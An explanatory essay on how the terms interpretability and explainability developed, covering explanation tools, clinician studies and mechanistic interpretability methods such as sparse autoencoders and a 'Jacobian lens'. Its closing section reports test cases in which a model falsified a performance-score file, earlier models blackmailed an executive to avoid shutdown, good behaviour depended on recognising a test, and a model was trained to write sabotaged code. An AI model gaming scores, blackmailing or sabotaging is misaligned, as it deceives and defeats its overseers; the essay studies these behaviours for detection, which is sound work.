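Statisticians had long spoken of interpreting a regression, meaning reading its weights and working out what they implied. Machine-learning researchers probably took the word from them. The word suits a readable model, which a person can interpret without the model producing anything extra. An explainable system, in the ordinary sense, has to give the person an account. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, note that the early research of the 1990s often used neither term.

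In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complained that "interpretable" had no agreed meaning, yet machine-learning conferences often published papers that used it as if it were a mathematical term. He separated two questions that the term covered. The first is how the model works, which people might answer by working through the whole model themselves, by understanding what each input and weight means, or by understanding the training algorithm. The second is what else people can learn from the model, which post hoc methods try to answer.

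Later authors disagree about which of Lipton's questions "interpretability" refers to. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite him for the view that it concerns how the model works. Sokol and Flach cite the same paper for a usage in which "interpretability" refers to post hoc methods and "transparency" refers to how the model works.

Doran and colleagues responded to Lipton's complaint in 2017 by comparing the vocabulary of four research communities. They looked for words that appeared unusually often within 20 words of "explain" or "explanation" in conference papers. At NIPS, these included "methods", "algorithms" and "results", which suggested an interest in how networks turn inputs into outputs. In computational linguistics, they included "features", "examples" and "words". Cognitive scientists wrote about participants, tasks and effects, since they were mostly trying to explain the human mind. Word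 lists are a rough guide to what authors meant, but these suggest that researchers who wrote about explanation were often working on different problems.

A House of Lords committee that took evidence on AI in 2017 remarked that many witnesses spoke of "transparency" while others said "interpretability" or "explainability", sometimes interchangeably (quoted in Carvalho et al.). The committee settled on "intelligibility". Caruana and colleagues had already called their pneumonia models "intelligible", but the word did not replace the others.

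### DARPA's choice of "explainable"

Gunning and Aha write that DARPA could have called its programme "interpretable", the usual word in machine learning, or "comprehensible" or "transparent". They say that "explainable" reflected both the programme's aim of making systems understandable through effective explanations and its interest in psychology.

Their definition requires more than a readable model. An explainable system should be able to explain its rationale to a user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The bank's three-rule list does the first and last well, because a loan officer can see exactly how it will treat the next applicant. But she can't see from the list whether it makes more mistakes about some groups, such as seasonal workers.

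DARPA's plan also treated interpretability as one part of explainable AI. Interpretable models were one of its three strategies. One of its examples, the Bayesian rule list, was partly the work of Rudin, who later used "explainable" for the approach she opposed.

### The surveys, 2018 to 2026

Gilpin and colleagues observed in 2018 that authors were using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and argued that there were important reasons to distinguish them. Yet their own survey mixes the terms. Its subtitle describes it as an overview of interpretability, and its abstract opens with a surge of work in XAI.

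Also in 2018, Adadi and Berrada described the two concepts as closely related and noted that machine-learning researchers preferred "interpretable". Carvalho and colleagues checked this preference against Google searches from 2004 to May 2019 and found that "machine learning interpretability" was more popular than "machine learning explainability". The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because people who preferred "explainability" might have searched for "explainable AI" instead. Carvalho and colleagues then used both words broadly, to refer to what humans can understand. A year later, Molnar and colleagues kept "interpretable machine learning" in their title but counted publications under both names.

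Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, explicitly equate interpretability with explainability, and interpretable machine learning with explainable AI. They did so to avoid excluding work because of its terminology. They also point out that researchers who distinguish the terms have not agreed on the difference. Their definition of an explanation covers the reasoning, functioning or behaviour of a machine-learning model, but they based it partly on a sentence from the 2004 paper about Full Spectrum Command, which had no machine-learning model.

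Other surveys describe a distinction between the terms but do not apply it. Haji Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, discuss the difference for several paragraphs, then disregard it to cover all the related work. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, associate "interpretable" with models that people can understand by design and "explainable" with techniques that make results understandable. They add that some studies treat interpretability as a subfield of explainability, but say they do not intend to distinguish the two.

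Recent publication counts also group the different terms together. In 2025, Suh and colleagues searched for several sets of related terms and called all the results explainable AI papers. Stanford HAI's 2026 report counts papers on transparency and explainability as a single category.

### Why the names merged

The two groups used the same methods, whose creators had used both groups' terms. LIME stands for "Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations". SHAP stands for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", but the paper that introduced it is titled "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions". DARPA gave LIME as an example of explainable AI, although LIME's creators had published it as machine-learning research. Anyone who used or cited these methods had little reason to think that "interpretable" and "explainable" referred to separate subjects.

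Researchers also used both words in the names of their meetings. Of the 14 workshops and similar events that Carvalho and colleagues list, five have a form of "interpret" in their names and eight a form of "explain". At first the choice of word largely followed the type of conference. The machine-learning conferences ICML and NIPS hosted meetings on interpretability in 2016 and 2017, while IJCAI, a general AI conference, hosted one on explainable AI in 2017. By 2019 the pattern had weakened. AAAI, another general AI conference, had a workshop on "network interpretability", and the computer-vision conference CVPR had one on explainable AI. The FICO competition, which began at the NIPS symposium on interpretable machine learning, was called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge.

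Researchers also defined the two terms in similar words. Carvalho and colleagues quote the AI researcher Tim Miller, who defined interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. Sokol and Flach give almost the same definition for explainability, attribute it to Biran and Cotton, and note that Miller adopted it. Doshi-Velez and Kim had defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which makes explaining part of interpretability.

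Surveys strengthened the habit of using the two terms interchangeably. A survey needs to cover both, because a search for "explainable" alone will miss the additive models for pneumonia and a search for "interpretable" alone will miss much of DARPA's programme. Nauta and colleagues, for example, searched the titles of papers from twelve conferences for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". Once the results are in one set of tables, readers can cite any of them under either name.

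But the surveys cannot have been the first to treat the two terms as the same, because witnesses before the House of Lords committee were already doing so in 2017, and Gilpin and colleagues reported the practice a year later. Shared methods are a more likely origin, since LIME and SHAP were available by then. DARPA's funding may also have encouraged researchers to describe existing work as XAI, though the evidence is circumstantial.

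### Rival distinctions

Rudin distinguishes the two terms most sharply. As Marcinkevičs and Vogt summarise it, interpretable machine learning means designing models that are inherently interpretable, while explainable machine learning means providing post hoc explanations for black boxes. Under this distinction, the bank's rule list is interpretable machine learning, and the surrogate tree for its ensemble is explainable machine learning. Marcinkevičs and Vogt follow this usage only "for the sake of convenience" and acknowledge that many authors make no distinction.

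Gilpin and colleagues want explainable models to be both interpretable and complete. A description is interpretable if it is simple enough for the user and uses words that mean something to her. It is complete if it describes the system accurately enough for her to anticipate its behaviour, and it becomes more complete as it covers more situations. A printout of every weight in a neural network would be perfectly complete but not interpretable. "The model looks at your finances" is interpretable, but it doesn't let her anticipate much of the model's behaviour. Because explainable models need both qualities, they are a subset of interpretable ones.

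*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* (Kök, Okay and colleagues, 2022) calls interpretable machine learning a subset of XAI. This is literally correct, because machine learning is one kind of AI. The soldiers in Full Spectrum Command, for example, used explainable AI but no machine learning. But nearly all current work in the field concerns trained models, so the two terms cover almost the same work.

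These proposals cannot all be used together. Rudin's two categories do not overlap, whereas Kök and colleagues treat interpretable machine learning as part of explainable AI. Gilpin and colleagues reverse the order, treating explainable models as a subset of interpretable ones. They are classifying models rather than fields of research, so the last two proposals do not strictly contradict each other, although a reader could easily think they do.

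Authors also disagree about whether an explanation has to describe how a model works internally. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues connect explainability with a model's internal logic and interpretability with the relationship between its inputs and outputs. Under Rudin's distinction, people can read the logic of an interpretable model, while an explanation may come from a method that doesn't use the model's internal logic.

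In another distinction from Sokol and Flach's catalogue, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe interpretability as a passive characteristic that lets people make sense of a model, and explainability as an active one that depends on what the model does to clarify how it works. Sokol and Flach define explainability as insights that lead to understanding, and that understanding depends on the user's background knowledge as well as on the model. They complain that many other definitions are circular, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it".

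Doran and colleagues describe four kinds of system. An opaque system gives users no insight into how it reaches its outputs. Users can study the mathematics an interpretable system uses to calculate its output. A comprehensible system can remain opaque, but gives users words or pictures that help them connect the input with the output. A truly explainable system would also produce the line of reasoning that connects them. By this standard, most of what researchers call explainable AI only helps people construct their own explanations.

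### Three test cases

The definitions work well for a short rule list, which nearly everyone would call interpretable. They are harder to apply to a decision tree with 500 leaves (the endpoints that give its answers), a linear model with 300 features, or LIME's explanation of an image classifier.

| Distinction | Tree with 500 leaves | Linear model with 300 features | LIME explanation of an image classifier |
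|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Interpretable by type, but a black box if nobody can follow it | Interpretable by type, but a black box if nobody can follow it | Explainable, not interpretable |
| Gilpin and colleagues | The whole tree is complete, and one path is interpretable | The whole model is complete, and a short summary is interpretable | Interpretable, but complete only near one photograph |
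| Kök and colleagues | Within both fields | Within both fields | Within both fields |
| Doran and colleagues | Interpretable to a trained user | Interpretable to a trained user | Comprehensible |

A tree with 500 leaves and two branches at each test contains 499 tests, too many for anyone to keep in mind. But if the tree is balanced, a single applicant goes through only eight or nine of them. The last test for the bank's applicant might be whether her debt burden is above 44%. It is 45%, so she reaches a leaf labelled "refuse", while the leaf beside it is labelled "approve". She can conclude that debt payments of 1,320 or less would have got her the loan.

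This explanation is exact and needs no surrogate model. Sokol and Flach recommend letting an algorithm search large trees for such pairs of leaves, because people can no longer reason about the whole tree. Rudin's distinction has no obvious place for this procedure, which comes after training, like a post hoc method, but has none of the uncertainty about fidelity that she criticises. The definition by Gilpin and colleagues is more helpful, since it allows one path to be a good explanation for one applicant even though the whole tree is unreadable.

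Readable parts don't always lead to understanding, either. Sokol and Flach cite a study in which people without technical training could follow a picture of a decision tree but wrongly assumed that the feature tested first was the most important.

In the linear model, each feature has one weight, and multiplying that weight by the applicant's value for the feature gives the feature's contribution to her score. Suppose her 300 contributions total −40 points, with −12 from the five largest and −28 from the other 295. If the bank tells her the top five reasons, each is true, but together they account for only 30% of the total. Caruana and colleagues' sorted lists of reasons for hospital readmissions had the same limitation.

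Lipton argued that a linear model with very many features is no more interpretable in itself than a compact neural network. Marcinkevičs and Vogt repeat the point and add that a linear model with few features is easy to understand. Authors who list linear models as interpretable without mentioning their size classify them by the form of the equation. That is convenient for organising a survey, but a bank cannot use it to judge whether its loan officers could use the model.

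For Rudin, the snow patches that LIME highlighted for the misclassified husky are a clear case of explanation without interpretability, because they came from a separate linear model and the network remained a black box. Doran and colleagues would call the combination of LIME and the network comprehensible, because LIME shows the patches but the user has to recognize them as snow.

Under the definition by Gilpin and colleagues, if LIME makes the network explainable, the network must also be interpretable, which Rudin would deny. If LIME does not make the network explainable, because its explanation holds only near one photograph, then the best-known method in explainable AI does not produce explainable models. Gilpin and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by asking how simple an explanation is and how faithful it is to the model. Both questions can be answered for all three cases without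 deciding whether to call the model explainable or interpretable.

Rudin's distinction is still the most useful of the four for someone affected by a decision, because it depends on whether the thing people can read is also the thing that made the decision. The large tree and the linear model show that she needs a third category, for models whose workings are visible but too extensive to follow.

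### Gains and losses

Treating the two terms as synonyms made relevant research easier to find. The title search by Nauta and colleagues returned 606 papers. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and similar items, 494 remained, of which 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model. A narrower search would have needed less sorting, but it would have separated papers on the same subject according to which term they used.

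In their review of explainable AI in software engineering, Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues found that most of the explanations in their 24 selected studies came from models that were readable in themselves, often as the models' own weights. Under Rudin's definitions, most of the review would be about interpretable machine learning, so a strict reading of the names could exclude much of what it covers.

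The same review shows how using the terms loosely can lead to mistakes. It lists random forests as inherently interpretable, alongside linear regression and decision trees, but the bank's ensemble of 500 trees is a random forest, and nobody can follow it.

Buyers of AI systems face a more practical difficulty. Suppose the bank asks two suppliers for an "explainable" loan model. One delivers a short rule list, and the other delivers an ensemble with a surrogate tree that matches its predictions 94% of the time. Both models are explainable as most surveys now use the word, but the bank can be sure of giving every refused applicant the rule that led to her refusal only if it uses the rule list.

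Surveys that merged the two fields kept the distinction under other names. Carvalho and colleagues separate intrinsic from post hoc interpretability. Nauta and colleagues write *f* for the model and *e* for the method that explains it, and note that *e* = *f* when the model is interpretable by design. The bank could therefore avoid the problem by asking its suppliers whether their models are interpretable by design, instead of whether they are explainable.

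### The name "mechanistic interpretability"

While surveys were starting to use the two older terms interchangeably, Chris Olah, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". He used it for his attempts to work out what the individual parts of a neural network do and how they combine into larger mechanisms, called circuits. He wanted to distinguish this work from methods such as heatmaps, which show the parts of an input that matter but not how the network gets from the input to its output.

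The name was first used for research on image models. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a separate community formed around explaining language models and was at first mostly unaware of the mechanistic work. The two groups clashed when they met, but the dispute eventually led them to reconsider and combine their methods.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four ways in which researchers use the word "mechanistic":

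- In the narrow technical sense, the research must make a causal claim about the model. A researcher might switch off part of a network and show that it can no longer tell huskies from wolves.
- In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals counts, including one that only records which parts are active when the network sees snow.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the word refers to a particular movement of researchers who use it for their own work.
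- In the broad cultural sense, it covers the whole field of interpretability.

Under the last two senses, researchers who run identical experiments can be classified differently. If two teams each switch off the same part of a network, both are doing mechanistic work in the narrow technical sense, but only one may belong to the movement. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the word's several meanings to this division between communities. They also report that the older community of language researchers now embraces the broad cultural sense. But *Unboxing the Black Box*, published a year later, concludes that academics have not widely adopted the term. Both may be right if the term is popular among specialists in language models but uncommon among other academics.

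*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter definition, with four conditions. An explanation must concern the network itself, apart from the larger system around it. It must be "ontic", meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. It must explain why something happens by identifying the mechanism that produces it. It must also be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove it wrong. LIME's explanation of the husky would fail, because its linear model imitates the network's outputs without identifying any mechanism inside it.

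This definition would settle many cases if researchers accepted it, but people could still use the term to show which community they belong to. It also defines the term by methods that were in use before the term became popular. In DARPA's programme, the Raytheon BBN team labelled the units of a network with concepts, which would count as mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense. Charles River Analytics' causal experiments in the same programme came close to the narrow sense as well.

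## Explanation in deployed systems, from company tools to language models, 2018 to 2026

Technology companies turned explanation methods into software for other businesses. In 2018 Google released the What-If Tool, which lets a user edit a case and see how a model's output changes, and a year later it added feature attributions to its cloud service. IBM published AI Explainability 360, a free collection of methods, in 2019. Microsoft released a free toolkit the same year that could train readable models, including additive models like the one for pneumonia, and could also explain black-box models that had already been trained. *InterpretML* (2019), the paper that introduced it, lists debugging and regulatory compliance among the toolkit's purposes.

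Interpretability tools spread faster than knowledge of how people used them. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of data scientists and other professionals in industry, noted that researchers still knew little about how interpretability affected people who built models professionally.

### Who received the explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so came from about 20 organisations, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. This second group described which methods they had used, for whom and why.

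The data scientists without explanation tools mostly wanted help with their own work, such as finding out why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. One had 60 features and suspected that five would work as well. Others wanted a warning when new data began to differ from the training data. Financial firms also had to pass internal audits, and hoped to use explanations to check that a small change in an input did not cause a large change in the output. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation software, led these interviews and asked whether explainability would help, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

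Among organisations that already used explanations, the main readers were engineers checking a model before deployment. Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues list in detail, five were for machine-learning engineers and the other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. Six of the eight used feature attribution, most often with Shapley values. The only counterfactual explanations, for a model concerned with access to Medicare, also went to engineers, although Wachter and colleagues had designed such explanations for the people a decision affects. Nobody in the study reported deploying a global explanation.

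The interviews suggest several reasons why so few explanations reached the public. Explanations often conflicted with specialists' judgement because the model had picked up a pattern with no causal basis, so some organisations had a specialist check each explanation first. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and plausible counterfactuals were hard to find. Explanations could also reveal information about people in the training data. One research scientist said that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, but that for some organisations it had become a box to tick.

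The sample was small and far from random. Members of the Partnership on AI were probably more interested in explanation than most companies, so if they rarely showed explanations to the public, other companies may have done so even less often. Lenders were a partial exception because American law already required them to give reasons for refusing credit. One company in the study wanted to show customers how it had reached its underwriting decisions.

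### Data scientists and the planted faults

If engineers were the main users, it mattered whether the tools helped them find faults. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) with faults they had planted. They first asked six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then altered some of the features in American census data from 1994 to create those problems, and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

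Eleven people at a large technology company each received the data, a model and a tutorial. Six used InterpretML with a readable additive model, and five used SHAP with an ensemble of decision trees. All eleven answered questions that should have led them to the six problems. Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
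| Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed between two and three problems each on average. Most of these were in the last two rows, which required general knowledge of machine learning more than a close reading of the charts. Participants noticed the four faults hidden in the data in only 11 of 44 possible cases, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

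The error in the age data shows how a chart can reassure people. Because it gave many high earners a recorded age of 38, the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age, and the chart showed a sharp peak there. One participant could not think of a reason for the peak but decided that it made sense because the explanation showed it so clearly. Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

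A survey of 197 data scientists used the same data and models. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were just as willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated it favourably for deployment. More experienced data scientists were less likely to be misled by the altered charts.

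People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and with less effort. That supports Rudin's preference for readable models, though several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which makes InterpretML. The experiments showed that explanations often failed to expose faults, but because no group worked without a tool, they did not show whether people would have found more faults without explanations. DARPA's user studies had similarly found that people liked explanations more reliably than they benefited from them.

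### The dispute in medicine

In medicine, the argument was about whether to show explanations to doctors at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that explanation methods could not do what people expected of them for individual patients. Suppose a program diagnoses a kidney disease from a scan, and its heatmap highlights the kidney. The doctor recognises the kidney's shape and feels reassured, but she can only guess whether the program relied on that shape or on a meaningless pattern of pixels in the same place. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, the proper use of explanations is to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

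*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), an article in *Science*, argued that if the US Food and Drug Administration required explanations for black-box AI devices, manufacturers would have to add post hoc methods, which would give patients an approximation of the model's reasoning. Many of the AI devices the agency had cleared used black boxes.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues answered seven such criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). They accepted the objection about heatmaps but argued that it does not apply equally to all data, because a blood-glucose level, unlike a pixel, has meaning by itself. If an attribution shows that a prediction depended mainly on a patient's glucose and weight, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense and compare it with the patient's other test results.

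The asthma rule partly supports both sides. Doctors recognised the fault because asthma is a feature with a clear meaning, as Cinà and colleagues would expect. But they were reviewing the model as a whole before anyone had used it on patients, which is close to the audit Ghassemi recommends. Attributions for single patients might have hidden the fault, since few patients had asthma.

Another criticism, which LeCun had made in 2017, is that clinical trials make explanations unnecessary. Cinà and colleagues see no need to choose between trials and explanations. They argue that trials are slow and expensive, and that an explanation can reveal that a model is medically implausible before anyone pays for a trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs whose mechanism is unknown, noting that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to understand how a complex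 device can fail.

They are less convincing about misuse. They compare explanations with *p*-values, the standard measure of statistical significance, which researchers often misunderstand but still use, and they recommend better training. But researchers still misuse *p*-values after generations of statistics courses, and the data scientists who trusted the planted faults had tutorials available.

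Ethicists also disagree about whether explanations are necessary. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of 44 papers on AI systems that support clinical decisions, found 27 that did not consider explanations an ethical requirement and 17 that did. Many of the 27 made exceptions based on, for example, the risks or what patients wanted. A common argument was that demanding explanations from AI would be a double standard, because people also make decisions that nobody can fully explain. Lipton had answered a version of this argument in 2017.

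### Tests with clinicians

Both sides made claims about how clinicians would behave, but for years few researchers tested those claims. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which health professionals had evaluated explanations of image-reading programs. They rejected another 90 papers at the last stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Only 12 of the 51 appeared in journals written mainly for clinicians.

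The results depended on the type of explanation. In several studies, methods that show similar cases or refer to medical concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and their measured performance. Heatmaps and other attributions more often improved only their opinions. The comparison is tentative because the studies used different tasks and many had few participants.

An explanation can help much less than the prediction it accompanies. In one study in the review, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase could be due to chance.

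Dermatologists gained more from explanations in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). When 76 dermatologists saw only a program's diagnosis, their balanced accuracy was 79.9%. This measure averages the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they correctly dismissed. It rose to 82.7% when the program also gave explanations resembling a dermatologist's own. The improvement was statistically significant, but 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change.

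Both studies took place outside ordinary clinical work. Zhongshan Hospital in China has used a program that recommends insulin doses, with explanations, since December 2022. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test in which eight of the hospital's clinicians considered the records of 40 patients. The researchers reported only a slight improvement in accuracy that was not significant, although a test with eight people could easily miss a modest benefit.

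Explanations can also make clinicians agree with a program when it is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. One of these deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, and explanations helped clinicians accept the correct ones and reject the others. But in three of the 11, clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when they were short on time or found an explanation very reassuring.

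### What language models changed

Meanwhile, companies were adopting a different kind of AI, large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations using AI rose from 58% in 2019 to 88% in 2025, although the wording of the question changed slightly. Much of the later growth came from language models. Companies then began to use agents, language models that can also take actions, such as searching the web, editing files and sending emails. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

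Feature attribution is much less informative for language models. The bank's ensemble has a few dozen features and one output. If the bank instead gave a language model an applicant's 2,000-word file and asked for a 300-word recommendation, a complete attribution would contain 600,000 numbers, one for each word of the file's contribution to each word of the answer. Even a good summary, such as that "debts" contributed most to "refuse", would not show how the model had weighed the applicant's debts against her income. Measuring a word's effect by deleting it can also mislead, because if the file mentions her debts in three places, deleting one mention may change nothing.

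A language model can, however, write its own explanation. The bank can ask the model why it recommended refusal and get a fluent paragraph about her debt burden. Users could similarly type WHY into MYCIN, which printed the rule it was using, whereas a language model produces its explanation by predicting more text. The explanation may therefore be no more connected to the decision than DARPA's woodpecker sentence was to the classifier.

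Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This should be more reliable than an explanation written afterwards, since the model can use the earlier text in computing the answer, but it can still omit something important. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported that choice with arguments about the question and almost never mentioned the pattern, so someone who read only the reasoning would have had no way to discover what had caused the answer.

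### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability offers evidence that does not depend on what a model writes about itself. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, each of which produces an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers use. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the network represents more concepts than the list has numbers and spreads each concept across many numbers.

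One way to separate the concepts is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation *x* from a large dictionary of patterns:

*x* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is a pattern, which researchers call a feature, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly it is present. (These features are inside the network, unlike the input features of a loan model.) Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total of the *f*ᵢ, so that only a few features are active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it represents. One feature might be active wherever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, in any language.

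Features in one layer affect features in later layers, and researchers look for circuits among these connections. They test a proposed circuit by altering one of its features and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability research was in a race with the growing power of AI models. He wanted it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, because he thought it unacceptable for people not to understand how very capable systems worked. He also said that companies could not use opaque models for decisions like mortgages, where the law requires an explanation. Anthropic sells language models and employs one of the main groups doing this research, so Amodei had an interest in both arguments.

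He also reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Looking at each of the 30 million features for one minute would take a person 57 years without a break. Researchers therefore use other language models to label the features, but somebody has to check the labels. Circuits take longer to study. Anthropic said in March 2025 that a person needed several hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that its method captured only part of the computation.

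In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's activations, was more accurate, particularly on kinds of request absent from its training data. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

This was a serious setback, because a method meant to find a network's real concepts should be good at detecting one. But a probe can find only what its designers have thought to look for, because they need examples to train it, in this case examples of harmful requests. The developers of the pneumonia models had worried most about faults they had not thought of, and a probe would not have helped them with those.

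### The Jacobian lens

A more recent method produces words instead of unlabelled features. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Their "Jacobian lens" lists the tokens that an activation in the middle of the network makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

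To build the lens for one layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the layer's activation would affect the activation in the final layer, both at the same token and at all later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They then average the tables over 1,000 samples of text:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

where *h* is the activation in the chosen layer and *h*_final the one in the final layer. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to a single text. The model already has a matrix *W* that converts its final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The lens uses the same matrix to convert the earlier activation:

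lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J* *h*))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list that a person can read.

One prompt asked the model to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. Neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word "spider", but "spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers. To test whether the model used the concept of a spider to get the answer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" patterns the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts. For example, an activation with 0.8 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant" would then have 0.1 of "spider" and 0.8 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6.

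They repeated this with 50 factual prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. After the swap, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gave the answer that fitted the replacement in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

The "spider" pattern might already have contained some of the answer "8", in which case exchanging animals would also have exchanged numbers. To check, the researchers exchanged the answers directly and compared the layers at which each change took effect. Exchanging the intermediate steps took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it computed the number of legs.

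Another experiment tested whether the model used the representation found with the lens or whether it was only a by-product. The researchers built a representation of each intermediate step without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same concept. They split each representation into the part that the lens's patterns could express, typically 10% to 15% of the variation, and the remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the small part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the swap from affecting the small part.

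These experiments are stronger evidence than a heatmap, because in each one the researchers predicted a particular wrong answer and then made the model give it. In a broader test, they replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in 16 kinds of question, such as those asking for a country's capital or language. The swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

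The lens also covers only part of what a model does. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while a model was reading a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, evidently using information about the language that the replacement had not affected. The lens's patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations. Its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network, and in its basic form it can't show a concept that needs more than one token.

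Anthropic published the code. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains invited comments from outside researchers, including two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. That makes it less likely that the effect is specific to Claude, but most of the detailed results still come from Anthropic's researchers and models.

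### Developers judging their own agents

Companies that make language models now need explanations for much the same reason the pneumonia researchers did. They have to decide whether a system is safe to release, and its test results may not be enough to decide on. Agents make this harder because they can take hundreds of actions in a single task, and some of those actions may affect the test itself.

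Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. As it typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. "Realistic" appeared at the sentence where it decided to make the edit, and Anthropic thinks the model was probably aiming to make the figures look plausible. That is a reasonable guess, but a single word can fit several accounts of what the model was doing. The developers could also have found the problem by comparing the two versions of the file.

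The lens was more useful when a model's behaviour looked good. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Some earlier models had responded with blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some of the runs. Its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on treating the situation as a test, so the result was weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use than it had seemed. But the suppression may also have disrupted other computations.

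In another test, the developers trained a model to write sabotaged code, so they knew in advance what the lens should find. Even on ordinary programming requests, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's responses. It showed nothing similar for an unmodified model. This is a fair test of whether the lens can detect a fault, though sabotage that arises by accident may be harder to detect than sabotage trained in deliberately.

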